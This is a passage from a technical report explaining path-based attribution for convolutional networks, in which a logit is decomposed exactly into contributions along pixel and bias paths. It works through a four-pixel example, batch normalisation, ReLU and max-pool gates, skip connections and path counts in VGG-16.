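# Path-based attribution for convolutional networks: explaining an output as a sum over paths from pixels

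## Attribution maps, convolutional networks and what a path is

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, usually one score for each kind of object in a fixed list. It was the standard design for computer vision for years, and newer designs have taken over only part of that work. An attribution map is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel a number for its part in one chosen score. Path-based attribution is a way to compute and compare these maps. It relies on the fact that, for any one image, the score is exactly a sum of contributions, each running along a single chain of connections that starts at a pixel or at a constant stored in the network.

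### What an attribution map is for

Suppose a network gives a photograph a high score for "dog". An attribution map shows how much each pixel contributed to that score. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) treat the image as a list of input values from which the network computes one score per class. The user picks a class, and an attribution method returns one number per input value, its contribution to that class's score. Arranging these numbers in the shape of the image gives the map. People usually draw it as a heatmap, with red for pixels that raised the score and blue for pixels that lowered it. The name is not settled, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and several others.

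The uses are mostly practical. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, mention debugging and helping a doctor see which part of a scan produced a network's diagnosis.

Attribution concerns one score for one image. *Feature Visualization* (2017) treats the study of what a network has learned in general as a separate line of research. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pursued both in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. To visualize what the network had learned about a class, they kept the trained network fixed, started from a blank image, and adjusted the pixels until the class score was high, with a penalty on large pixel values. The result is a picture of the class as the network has stored it, not based on any particular photograph. To explain the score for a given photograph, they computed how strongly the class score depended on each pixel,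 which produced an attribution map.

A map may put large numbers on a dog's ear without showing whether the network contains anything like an ear detector. Finding that out requires studying the layers themselves. *Learned Features* describes how edges and simple textures appear in the earlier layers and more complex features in the later ones. Attribution maps address the first of three questions that Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) still distinguish in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*: where the evidence lies in an image, what a model encodes across images, and how its layers assemble the one from the other.

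Attribution maps are also not causal claims by themselves. A causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attribution methods give this effect only under extra assumptions, which papers rarely state.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A unit holds one number, computed from the values of units in the previous layer. The unit multiplies each of those values by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every image.

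In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every patch. Each filter therefore produces a grid of results, called a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each one's feature map is one channel of the layer, just as red, green and blue are the three channels of a colour photograph. The network that Simonyan and colleagues trained had 64 filters, and so 64 channels, in its first layer, and 1,000 units in its last, one per class.

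Between these layers sit a few simpler operations:

- A ReLU (rectified linear unit) lets a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.
- Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block with one number, either the largest in the block (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling).
- Batch normalisation rescales each channel to keep training stable. Once training is over its constants no longer change, so it just multiplies each channel by one number and adds another.

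A logit is the raw score that the last layer outputs for a class. A final step, the softmax, converts all the logits together into probabilities. Attribution work mostly uses the logit, so that a map for "dog" concerns only the score for "dog". The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell, which is the reason Simonyan and colleagues gave for using logits when they generated their class pictures.

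The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and every other pixel stays the same. If the derivative is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. If it is negative, brightening the pixel slightly lowers the logit. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

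A lot of confusion about saliency maps comes from mixing up how fast the output changes with an input and how much that input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second. But if someone has put 200 euros into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 210 euros of the final capital and the second for 100. Both rankings are correct. The derivatives show what would change the total, while the contributions show what the total consists of, which is what path sums measure.

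### A path through the network

A path starts at a pixel, follows one connection to a unit in the first layer, then one connection to a unit in each following layer until it reaches the logit. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) gives this definition for fully connected networks, where every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer. The definition also works for convolutional networks because, as *When Explanations Lie* (2019) notes, a convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication. Many of the matrix's entries are zero, because a unit has no connection to pixels outside its patch, and many are repeated, because the filter is the same everywhere, but the matrix still has one entry per pair of units.

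Even a modest fully connected network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 784 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 784 million paths.

For a given image, most paths may contribute nothing to the output. Each ReLU along a path acts as a gate, with the value 1 if it lets its number through and 0 if it does not. Max pooling acts in the same way, with 1 for the largest entry in a block and 0 for the others. The gate values along a path are multiplied together, so a single 0 makes the path's contribution zero. A path is open if every gate on it is 1. The network also adds biases, so some paths, called bias paths, start at a bias inside the network rather than at a pixel and run from there to the output.

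Some papers define a path differently. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the input pixel and counts only hidden units. It also allows a path to have several units in one layer, which makes it a bundle of paths that each have one unit per layer. *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) uses locations instead of single units, so each link in the chain is one position in a feature map together with the values of all its channels.

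### The other meaning of "path"

The literature on "path attribution" mostly uses "path" in a different sense from this report. In Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, a path is a route between two images. It begins at a baseline, typically an all-black image, and ends at the photograph. Along the straight route, the picture fades in from black. The method computes the derivative for each pixel at many points along the route (20 to 300 runs of the network, by their estimate) and accumulates the results. Other routes between the same two images give other attribution maps.

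This usage is well established. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, define a path function as a continuous, piecewise smooth curve from the baseline to the input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) and the survey by Sarpong and Commey use the word in the same sense. The chapter *Saliency Maps* applies the term "path-attribution" more broadly, to any method that compares the image with a reference image, including some that follow no curve.

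The two notions have little in common apart from the name. A route between images consists of complete images, and someone has to choose a second image to define it. A path through the network is a chain of units and depends only on the network and the photograph. The two are connected because the derivative that Integrated Gradients computes at each point on its route is a sum over paths through the network, as Ancona and colleagues' version of the chain rule shows. "Path" without further qualification here means the chain of units.

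### One image, one affine function

A network's logit is a complicated function of the pixels because its gates, such as which ReLUs are on, depend on the image. For a fixed image, every ReLU is either on or off and every max-pooling block has selected one input, so each of these operations amounts to multiplication by a known 1 or 0. The other operations (convolution, average pooling, and batch normalisation after training) only multiply by constants and add constants. The whole network therefore acts on this image as an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Multiplying out the brackets in this function gives one term for each path.

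This happens even in a one-pixel network that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. Its output is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It has one hidden unit and one output unit, each with weight −1 and bias 1.

Let the pixel be 0.5. The hidden unit computes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the gate is open. The path from the pixel contributes 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5. The path from the hidden unit's bias contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, and the output's own bias contributes 1. The total is 0.5, which equals f(0.5).

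If the pixel is 2 instead, the hidden unit computes −1 and the gate closes. The pixel's path and the hidden bias then contribute nothing, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output bias.

Neither case involves an approximation. Simonyan and colleagues presented their derivative map as a linear approximation to the score near the image. For a network of this kind, the approximation is exact until a gate flips, provided its constant term is included. After that, the score is a different affine function of the image, with different weights. Lim and colleagues therefore describe the network as a patchwork of linear models, one for each pattern of active and inactive units.

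### Why there is no single correct map

In the earlier example, the path sum gives no credit to the pixel with the value 2, because the derivative there is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues built the example to criticize this result, since the pixel is the network's only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients, with 0 as the baseline, gives the pixel the full 1. The path sum divides the output itself between the pixel and the network's constants, while Integrated Gradients divides the difference between the output here and the output at the baseline. Each method's credits add up to the quantity it divides, and further measurements on the network can't settle which quantity someone should want to explain.

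The problem also arises beyond toy networks. Akhtar and Jalwana discuss Srinivas and Fleuret's result that, in general, no attribution map of a piecewise linear function can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence, two properties that sound reasonable. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output from the baseline. Weak dependence requires the map to depend on the image only through the affine piece that the image falls in. Two images on the same piece would therefore have to get the same map, but they usually have different outputs, so the sum of the attributions cannot match the change in output for both.

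There is also no known correct map to compare against. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain derivative map highlights the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, highlights only the book. The network may really have used the book, absurd as that looks, and a person's opinion about where the dog is cannot rule it out. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two maps is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on which properties one wants a map to have. That seems right, but it does not make every map equally good. An attribution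 rule can have effects that its users never intended, and one can find them by working through the arithmetic.

Looking at paths shows where many of the methods differ. They all start from the same forward pass, the computation that produces the score, so the weights, gates and logit are the same. Ancona and colleagues showed that several well-known methods also multiply the weights along each path, include a factor for each nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, and add up the paths. The methods differ in that factor. The ordinary derivative uses the slope of the nonlinear function at that point, which for a ReLU is the gate, 1 or 0. Other methods use the ratio of the step's output to its input, or the ratio of their changes from a baseline. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the older DeconvNet method matches the derivative at convolutions and max pooling and differs only at the ReLU. There,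 it blocks a signal based on the sign of the value passed backward, regardless of the sign of the value passed forward.

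## Turning each layer into a fixed affine map

For one fixed image, a convolutional network is an affine function of the pixels because each of its layers is affine. A layer takes a list of numbers x and returns Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. The entry of W in row j and column i is the step value for the link from unit i in one layer to unit j in the next. The product for any path that runs from i to j includes this value as a factor. The gates of the ReLUs and max pools are also step values.

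### A four-pixel network

The running example is a network small enough to work out by hand. Its image is a row of four pixels with the values 1, 3, 2 and 0. A convolutional layer with no biases applies two filters to each of the three pairs of neighbouring pixels. Filter A = (1, 1) adds the two pixels, and filter B = (1, −1) subtracts the right one from the left. Batch normalisation then subtracts 2 from every A value and turns every B value into 2B + 1. After a ReLU, a max pool takes the largest of the three values in each channel. The output is y = 2A − B, where A and B are the pooled values.

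The table gives the whole forward pass. The values after batch normalisation are the pre-activations, the numbers that go into the ReLU.

| | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixels 2 and 3 | Pixels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after convolution | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| A pre-activation | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A ReLU gate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A pooling gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B after convolution | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| B pre-activation | −3 | 3 | 5 |
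| B ReLU gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B pooling gate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pools return 3 and 5, so y = 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. Only the second A position and the third B position have both gates open.

Most convolutional networks need only six kinds of layer:

| Layer | What it computes | Matrix for a fixed image | Step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Weighted sum over a patch, plus a bias | Mostly zeros, with the same weights in every row | The filter weight |
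| Batch normalisation (after training) | γ(x − μ)/σ + β | Diagonal | γ/σ |
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | Diagonal, with entries 0 or 1 | 1 if x is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Average pooling over n values | Their mean | n entries of 1/n in each row | 1/n |
| Max pooling | The largest value | A single 1 in each row | 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest |
| Skip connection around a block F | F(x) + x | The block's matrix plus the identity | An extra step of 1 |

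### Convolution

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write out the matrix for a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 image. The image, read row by row, becomes a list of 16 numbers, and the filter fits in four places, so the matrix has 16 columns and 4 rows. Each row contains the nine filter weights and seven zeros, and the rows differ only in the positions of the weights. In the running example, the rows for filter A are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and those for filter B are (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1).

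Backpropagation uses the transpose of the same matrix. In Dumoulin and Visin's example, the transpose maps 4 numbers to 16.

When a layer has several input channels, each output channel applies a separate grid of weights to each input channel and adds up the results. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour photograph therefore has 27 weights in each row of the layer's matrix, and each pixel has three starting points for paths, one per colour.

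Stride is the distance the filter moves from one position to the next, and zero padding is a border of zeros around the image. For an image i pixels wide, a filter of width k, a stride of s and p zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. In the running example, the output width is (4 + 0 − 2)/1 + 1 = 3.

A stride of 2 keeps every other row of the stride-1 matrix, which can leave some pixels unused. For a row of six pixels, a filter of width 3, a stride of 2 and no padding, the formula gives two positions, which cover pixels 1 to 3 and pixels 3 to 5. The sixth pixel's column in the matrix is all zeros, so no path starts there, and every path-based map assigns it zero regardless of its value.

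Padding adds columns to the matrix, but they only multiply zeros and can be deleted. The remaining matrix has fewer connections at the edges. With four pixels, a filter of width 3 and one zero at each end, the four rows have 2, 3, 3 and 2 connections to real pixels, for a total of 10 instead of 12. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (2024) gives an explicit formula for this count for convolutions with stride and padding. Edge pixels also have fewer connections without padding. In the running example, pixels 1 and 4 each belong to one patch, while pixels 2 and 3 each belong to two, so the middle pixels start with twice as many paths.

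### Batch normalisation and fusing

After training, batch normalisation uses four constants per channel. Two of them, μ and σ, are estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values over the training data. (The formula for σ includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero.) The other two, γ and β, are a scale and a shift learned during training. The layer computes γ(x − μ)/σ + β, which is the same as

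(γ/σ)x + (β − γμ/σ).

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the technique, uses one γ and one β for each feature map, so every position in a channel gets the same scale and shift. Different sets of constants can give the same map. Channel B in the running example has a scale of 2 and a shift of 1, which could come from γ = 4, σ = 2, μ = 1 and β = 3. Paths from the pixels depend only on the scale, and the shift starts a separate bias path.

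Batch normalisation usually comes straight after a convolution, and the two can then merge into one layer, a step known as fusing. Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AlphaGo*, derive it by putting the convolution's output into the formula:

γ((w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) − μ)/σ + β = (γw₁/σ)x₁ + … + (γwₙ/σ)xₙ + [γ(b − μ)/σ + β].

The right-hand side is an ordinary convolution with weights γw/σ and bias γ(b − μ)/σ + β. In the running example, filter A stays (1, 1) and gets a bias of −2, while filter B becomes (2, −2) with a bias of 1. At the third position, the fused filter B gives 2 × 2 − 2 × 0 + 1 = 5, as before.

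Fusing the normalisation into the convolution replaces two steps of a path, multiplying by w and then by γ/σ, with a single multiplication by their product, so path weights stay the same. It also merges the convolution's bias and the normalisation shift into one constant. Some relevance rules, which divide credit layer by layer, can give different maps before and after fusing.

Batch normalization makes the convolution's own bias b redundant. If b were 5 higher throughout training, the mean μ would be 5 higher too, and b − μ would stay the same. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore leave the bias out.

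The order of the layers affects whether a convolution and a normalisation can be fused. A ReLU between them prevents it. If the normalisation comes before a zero-padded convolution, the two still form an affine map, but not a standard convolution. The normalisation shifts the input values but not the padding, so the combined constant differs between the edges and the middle.

### Why training mode breaks the picture

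During training, batch normalisation computes μ and σ from the current mini-batch, the small group of images that the network processes together, instead of using stored values. In a convolutional layer, it pools all the values in a channel, across all positions and all images in the batch. An image's output therefore depends on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy consider this undesirable once the network is in use, so they switch to fixed statistics at that point.

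As a result, some attribution paths start in other images. Suppose the 2 subtracted from channel A in the running example were the channel's mean over a batch of two images, with everything else unchanged. Let the second image be (0, 0, 0, 1), whose A values are 0, 0 and 1. The original image's A values are 4, 5 and 2, so the mean of all six is 12/6 = 2. The second A position of the original image still has the pre-activation 5 − 2 = 3, but the 2 is no longer a constant. It is the sum of one sixth of each A value, so the last pixel of the second image contributes −1/6 to this pre-activation.

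Changing that pixel from 1 to 7 raises the mean to 3. The A pre-activations of the original image fall to 1, 2 and −1, the A pool returns 2, and y drops from 1 to −1. An attribution map that covers only the original image could not show the cause of this drop.

Real batch normalisation also divides by the batch's standard deviation, which adds a second route between the images. Let m be the number of values in the batch for one channel, and let x̂ be a value after normalisation but before γ and β. Ioffe and Szegedy's backward formulas give a slope of −γ(1 + x̂ᵢx̂ⱼ)/(mσ) from value j to a different output i. As m grows, each link weakens, but the number of links to each output grows in proportion.

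A worse problem is that the path sum misses part of the layer's output when μ and σ are computed from the batch. Doubling every value in the batch doubles both x − μ and σ, so the normalised values stay the same, apart from the effect of ε. The products of input value and slope, added up over the whole batch, therefore come to zero. The layer's output is γx̂ + β, but adding β to that zero gives only β, so the γx̂ part is lost. Putting the network in inference mode before computing a path sum avoids this, because μ and σ are then constants and the contributions of the pixels and the constants add up to the output.

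### ReLU gates, and what happens at zero

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) writes the ReLU for a given input as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying the fused convolution by this matrix keeps some rows unchanged and sets the others to zero. In the running example, it zeroes the third row for A and the first row for B. The constants in those rows also become zero, so a closed gate blocks the bias paths as well as the pixel paths.

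The third A position is a borderline case because its pre-activation is exactly 0. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs, and at 0 any slope from 0 to 1 is defensible, as Boustany (2024) notes in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Proactive Pseudo-Intervention*, define the gate as 1 whenever the input is zero or more, which would open it here, but the running example uses 0.

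The choice of gate value doesn't affect the forward pass, since either value times 0 gives 0, but it can affect the attribution map. The pre-activation of 0 is the sum of 2 from the third pixel, 0 from the fourth and −2 from the bias. If the gate is open, the third pixel passes on +2 and the bias passes on −2, so the pixel gets credit that the bias cancels, whereas a closed gate blocks all these contributions. The attributions add up to the correct output either way. In the running example, the pooling gate closes this position anyway, so the final map is the same under both conventions.

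Exact zeros would be too rare to worry about with perfectly precise numbers, but they can matter at finite precision. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) tested the choice of ReLU's slope at zero on real networks. They found considerable differences in the output of backpropagation about half of the time at the usual 32-bit precision. They were studying training, where a slope of 0 seemed to work best with plain gradient descent, so we can't infer much from their result about how often a heatmap would visibly change. It's still a good reason to state which convention a heatmap uses.

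### Pooling and ties

Average pooling is the same linear map for every image. Each of the n values in a block gets a step value of 1/n, so averaging a 7 × 7 feature map down to one number multiplies every path through it by 1/49.

The matrix for max pooling depends on the image. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the block's largest value. If blocks overlap, one unit can be the maximum of several, and its column then contains several 1s. The matrix is valid only while each block's maximum stays in the same position. Raising the first pixel of the running example from 1 to 3 would change the A pre-activations to 4, 3 and 0 and move the maximum from the second position to the first.

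When two or more values tie for the largest, the standard software libraries give the whole step value to the first of them, according to Boustany. The alternative is to split it equally among them. For four equal values, the step values are (1, 0, 0, 0) under the first rule and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) under the second. Both rules return the correct maximum, as would any other weights that add up to 1, but they divide the credit differently.

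The two rules can give very different slopes for the same function. One of Boustany's tests multiplies the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 by a variable t and takes the largest result. At t = 0 all four products are 0, so they tie. The first-index rule gives a slope of 1, because it follows the first number, while equal splitting gives 2.5, the average of the four.

Ties are common in flat areas of an image, such as the plain background of MNIST's handwritten digits. With the first-index rule, a uniform area may get a regular pattern of credited and uncredited pixels that reflects only the order in which the software reads the block. Ties are harmless when a ReLU has set every value in a block to 0, which happens often, because all the gates are then closed and no path gets through whichever value the pool selects.

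### Skip connections

A skip connection carries a layer's values past one or more later layers and adds them back in unchanged. Ruiz and colleagues write such a block as (Ŵ + I)x, where Ŵ is the block's own matrix with its gates included and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The identity adds one extra connection per unit, with a step value of 1. In some networks, a ReLU follows the addition, and its gate applies to both routes. If the skip connection contains a small convolution to change the number of channels, the convolution's weights replace the 1s.

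A path can go through each block's layers or skip them, so each block doubles the number of possible routes. Ling and colleagues worked with an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The network that rates board positions has 20 such blocks, each with two convolutional layers. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of used and skipped blocks, before counting the different units within each layer.

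### Composing two layers

Suppose one layer computes Wx + b and the next applies W′ and b′ to the result. Together they compute

W′(Wx + b) + b′ = (W′W)x + (W′b + b′).

Applying an affine map with matrix W and then one with matrix W′ gives another affine map, with matrix W′W. The entry of W′W that connects input i to output k is the sum of W′ₖⱼ × Wⱼᵢ over all units j in the layer between them. Each term multiplies the step value into unit j by the step value out of it. Composing all the layers this way makes each entry of the final matrix a sum over complete paths.

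Replacing the running example's max pool with an average gives a small case in which several routes meet. If we leave out the normalisation and the ReLU and average the three A values directly, the combined weights for the four pixels are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The middle pixels get double weight because each reaches the average through two positions. Applied to the image, these weights give 1/3 + 2 + 4/3 + 0 = 11/3, which is the mean of 4, 5 and 2.

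W′ multiplies the first layer's constants b just as it multiplies that layer's values, and the second layer then adds its own constants. Wang and colleagues leave the constants out, arguing that a bias does not interact directly with the input. They carry only the matrices back from the output to the pixels, which is enough to compute the pixels' contributions. But their equation, in which the matrix times the image equals the logits, fails for any network whose constants have a net effect on the output. Ruiz and colleagues keep a separate term for each layer's biases, and their total, including these terms, equals the output.

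Han and colleagues use the same composition rule with position vectors, which contain all the channel values at one location. Each of their steps is therefore an affine function from one vector to another instead of a single number.

In the running example, composing the fused convolution, the ReLU and the actual max pool leaves one row of weights per channel. The A pool's output is pixel 2 + pixel 3 − 2, which is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The B pool's output is 2 × pixel 3 − 2 × pixel 4 + 1, which is 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. Pixel 3 appears in both formulas, and the output layer multiplies the A pool by 2 and the B pool by −1.

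## The output as a sum over paths

Putting the formulas for the running example's two pooled values into y = 2A − B gives

y = 2 × pixel 2 + (2 − 2) × pixel 3 + 2 × pixel 4 − 4 − 1.

The coefficients 2 and −2 on pixel 3 come from different paths, one through each channel. Adding them to get 0 leaves the output correct but hides that the pixel reaches the output along two paths. A sum over paths keeps such terms separate.

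### Every path in the running example

Each of the six convolution units takes input from two pixels and has one route to the output, so the network has 12 pixel paths. Six bias paths start at the batch-normalisation shifts, one per unit. Eight of the pixel paths and four of the bias paths include a closed gate and contribute nothing. On the other six paths every gate is 1, so each path's weight is the product of its remaining step values.

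| Start of the path | Runs through | Starting value | Path weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 2 | Second A position | 3 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 6 |
| Pixel 3 | Second A position | 2 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Pixel 3 | Third B position | 2 | 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2 | −4 |
| Pixel 4 | Third B position | 0 | (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 2 | 0 |
| Shift of channel A | Second A position | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Shift of channel B | Third B position | 1 | −1 | −1 |

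The pixel paths add up to 6 and the bias paths to −5, which gives the output of 1. Adding up the contributions for each pixel gives the map (0, 6, 0, 0).

Three of the four pixels get a zero, each for a different reason that can't be seen from the map alone. Both paths from pixel 1 are closed. Pixel 3 contributes 4 through channel A and −4 through channel B, which cancel. Pixel 4 has an open path with a weight of 2, but its value is 0. Brightening pixel 4 slightly would raise the output, while doing the same to pixel 1 or 3 would not change it.

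### Unfolding the layers

The same bookkeeping works for any network of this kind. Take one hidden layer first. Hidden unit i has a bias bᵢ, a weight wᵢₚ from each pixel p and a gate gᵢ, so its value is gᵢ(bᵢ + Σₚ wᵢₚxₚ). The output has a bias c and a weight vᵢ from each hidden unit. Substituting the hidden values into the output and multiplying out the brackets gives

y = Σᵢ Σₚ vᵢgᵢwᵢₚxₚ + Σᵢ vᵢgᵢbᵢ + c.

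Each term of the double sum belongs to one pixel path, and each term of the single sum to one bias path. The constant c is a bias path with no steps, so its weight is 1. In a deeper network the xₚ are themselves units with a formula of the same form, and one can keep substituting until only pixels and biases remain. The result is the path-sum identity:

output = Σ over pixel paths (pixel value × path weight) + Σ over bias paths (bias × path weight).

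Lim and colleagues write the output with a separate sum for each layer in which a bias path can start. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) gives an earlier version that uses two lists with one entry per pixel path. One list holds each path's pixel value times its gates, and the other holds the product of its weights. The output is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Some papers, including *GLAI* (2025), use "path weight" for the product of the weights without the gates.

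*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves the identity for a much wider class of networks. It treats the network as a graph of units joined by one-way links, with no layers and no loops. The proof takes the units in an order where each one comes after those that feed it. A pixel equals the sum over its only path, which has no steps. For any later unit, the proof assumes that every unit feeding it equals the sum over the paths that end there. The later unit's value is its gated bias plus the sum of each feeding unit's value times the step value of the connecting link. Every path into this unit either starts at its bias or splits in exactly one way into a path to a feeding unit and a final link. Replacing the feeding units' values with their sums over paths therefore counts every path exactly once.

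Skip connections need no special treatment in this proof because they are only additional links in the graph. Average pooling and batch normalisation become ordinary affine units. Max pooling is harder, and Gonon and colleagues present their treatment of it as their main addition to older definitions. A ReLU opens or closes a whole unit, but a max pool opens one incoming link and closes the others. They therefore put the gate on the link and break ties by the first-index rule. This definition also covers pools that return the second or third largest value. Their framework includes ResNets, VGG networks, U-Nets and AlexNet.

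### What makes the sum exact

The derivation requires only that multiplication distributes over addition and that each layer's output equals its input times fixed step values, plus constants. A ReLU meets the second condition because max(x, 0) equals x times its gate. A sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function found in older networks, does not, because at an input of 0 its output is 0.5, while its slope times its input is 0. Attention, the central operation of transformers, falls outside the framework of Gonon and colleagues. Its weights depend on the image, so they are not constants.

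For ReLU networks, the sum over paths accounts for the whole output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, use the result that these networks correspond exactly to the continuous piecewise affine functions, which are affine on each of finitely many regions and don't jump at the borders. The coefficients on each region have a closed form in the network's weights, and the constant is the sum over the bias paths.

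The identity is true for every image, but only with the gates fixed at that image's values. Flipping a gate changes which paths are open.

The path sum doesn't depend on the scale of a ReLU unit's weights, which is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the network's function. Gonon and colleagues note that it doesn't change the product along any path either. In the running example, if we doubled filter A, changed its shift from −2 to −4 and halved its output weight to 1, pixel 2 would still contribute 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and the shift would still contribute −4.

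### How large the bias part can be

In the running example, the output is 1 and the bias paths contribute −5. The contributions in a pixel map therefore add up to 6 instead of 1, because the −5 does not correspond to any location in the image.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) tested how much biases matter in practice by setting them all to zero in more than 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This ruined most of the networks that use batch normalisation. Among the older networks without it, only one lost more than 1% of its performance. Because zeroing the biases also flips gates, the test measures how much a network relies on its biases, not how large the bias part is for a given image.

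Cutting the sum at a hidden layer gives a more direct measurement. The paths then start at that layer's units instead of at the pixels, and each unit's value is the starting value. The output equals the sum over these paths plus the bias paths that start later. In the running example, a cut right after the convolution gives 5 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = 6, and the shifts contribute the remaining −5. A cut after the ReLU gives 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, which is the full output.

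Grabska-Barwińska made such cuts throughout ResNet-50, a residual network with batch normalisation, for a photograph of a gazelle that scored 18.3. At many layers the sum was negative, so the later biases must have contributed more than the entire score. She then retrained the network while shrinking its biases to zero, and it recovered more than 99% of its performance. Every cut now gave the same total, 20.2, as the identity requires when there are no bias paths. The best maps she could extract hardly improved, and she concluded that a map need not account for the whole score to be useful.

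She attributes the negative sums to biases, which let a network store a quantity as a constant minus that quantity. Suppose a hidden unit feeds the output, and each has an incoming weight of −1 and a bias of 10. For an input of 1, the hidden unit holds 9 and the output is −9 + 10 = 1, so the network copies its input. The pixel path contributes 1, and the bias paths contribute −10 and 10. A cut at the hidden unit gives −9. Large bias terms like these result from how the network happens to encode the number. The −5 in the running example is different because nothing cancels it.

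### Counting the paths in VGG-16

VGG-16 is a widely used network with 13 convolutional layers, five max pools and three fully connected layers. To count the paths into one of its logits, one can walk backward from the logit and multiply by the number of inputs that a unit has in each layer. The logit takes input from 4,096 units, each of those from another 4,096, and each of those from 25,088. A pooling unit has four inputs. A unit with a 3 × 3 filter has nine inputs per channel of the previous layer, which makes 4,608 for 512 channels and 27 for the three colours of the image. The product is

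4,096² × 25,088 × 4⁵ × 4,608⁵ × 2,304³ × 1,152² × 576² × 27 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁵⁶.

This count includes links to the zero padding at the image borders. Leaving them out lowers it to about 9.6 × 10⁵⁵. Each of the five max-pooling layers passes only one of every four inputs, so at most one path in 1,024 is open for a given image, and the ReLUs can close more.

A computer can get such a count from a single forward pass. Gonon and colleagues show that the sum of the absolute path weights, with all gates open, equals the output of a modified network on an image of ones. The modification replaces every weight and bias with its absolute value and every max pool with a plain sum. Setting all weights to 1 and all biases to 0 then makes each path add exactly 1 to the output. For the running example, this gives 2 at each of the six convolution units and 12 at the output. The max pools must be replaced because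 leaving even one in can give the wrong sum. In a small counterexample from the paper, it gives 1 instead of 2.

A function can be simple even when it is a sum over a huge number of paths. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) writes a network's matrix for a fixed set of gates as a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active path through the hidden units. In a rank-one matrix, all rows are multiples of one row. In one example, the difference between the matrices for two sets of gates is a sum of six rank-one matrices but still has rank one.

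### Adding them all in one backward pass

Nobody could list 10⁵⁶ paths, but paths share most of their steps, so nobody has to. For each unit, let s be the sum of the weights of all paths from that unit to the output. At the output s is 1. At any other unit,

s(unit) = Σ over the units it feeds (step value of the link × s of the next unit).

When we work backward from the output, we have already computed every s on the right-hand side. The recursion works because all paths through a link share its step value as a factor, so we can multiply by it once instead of once per path.

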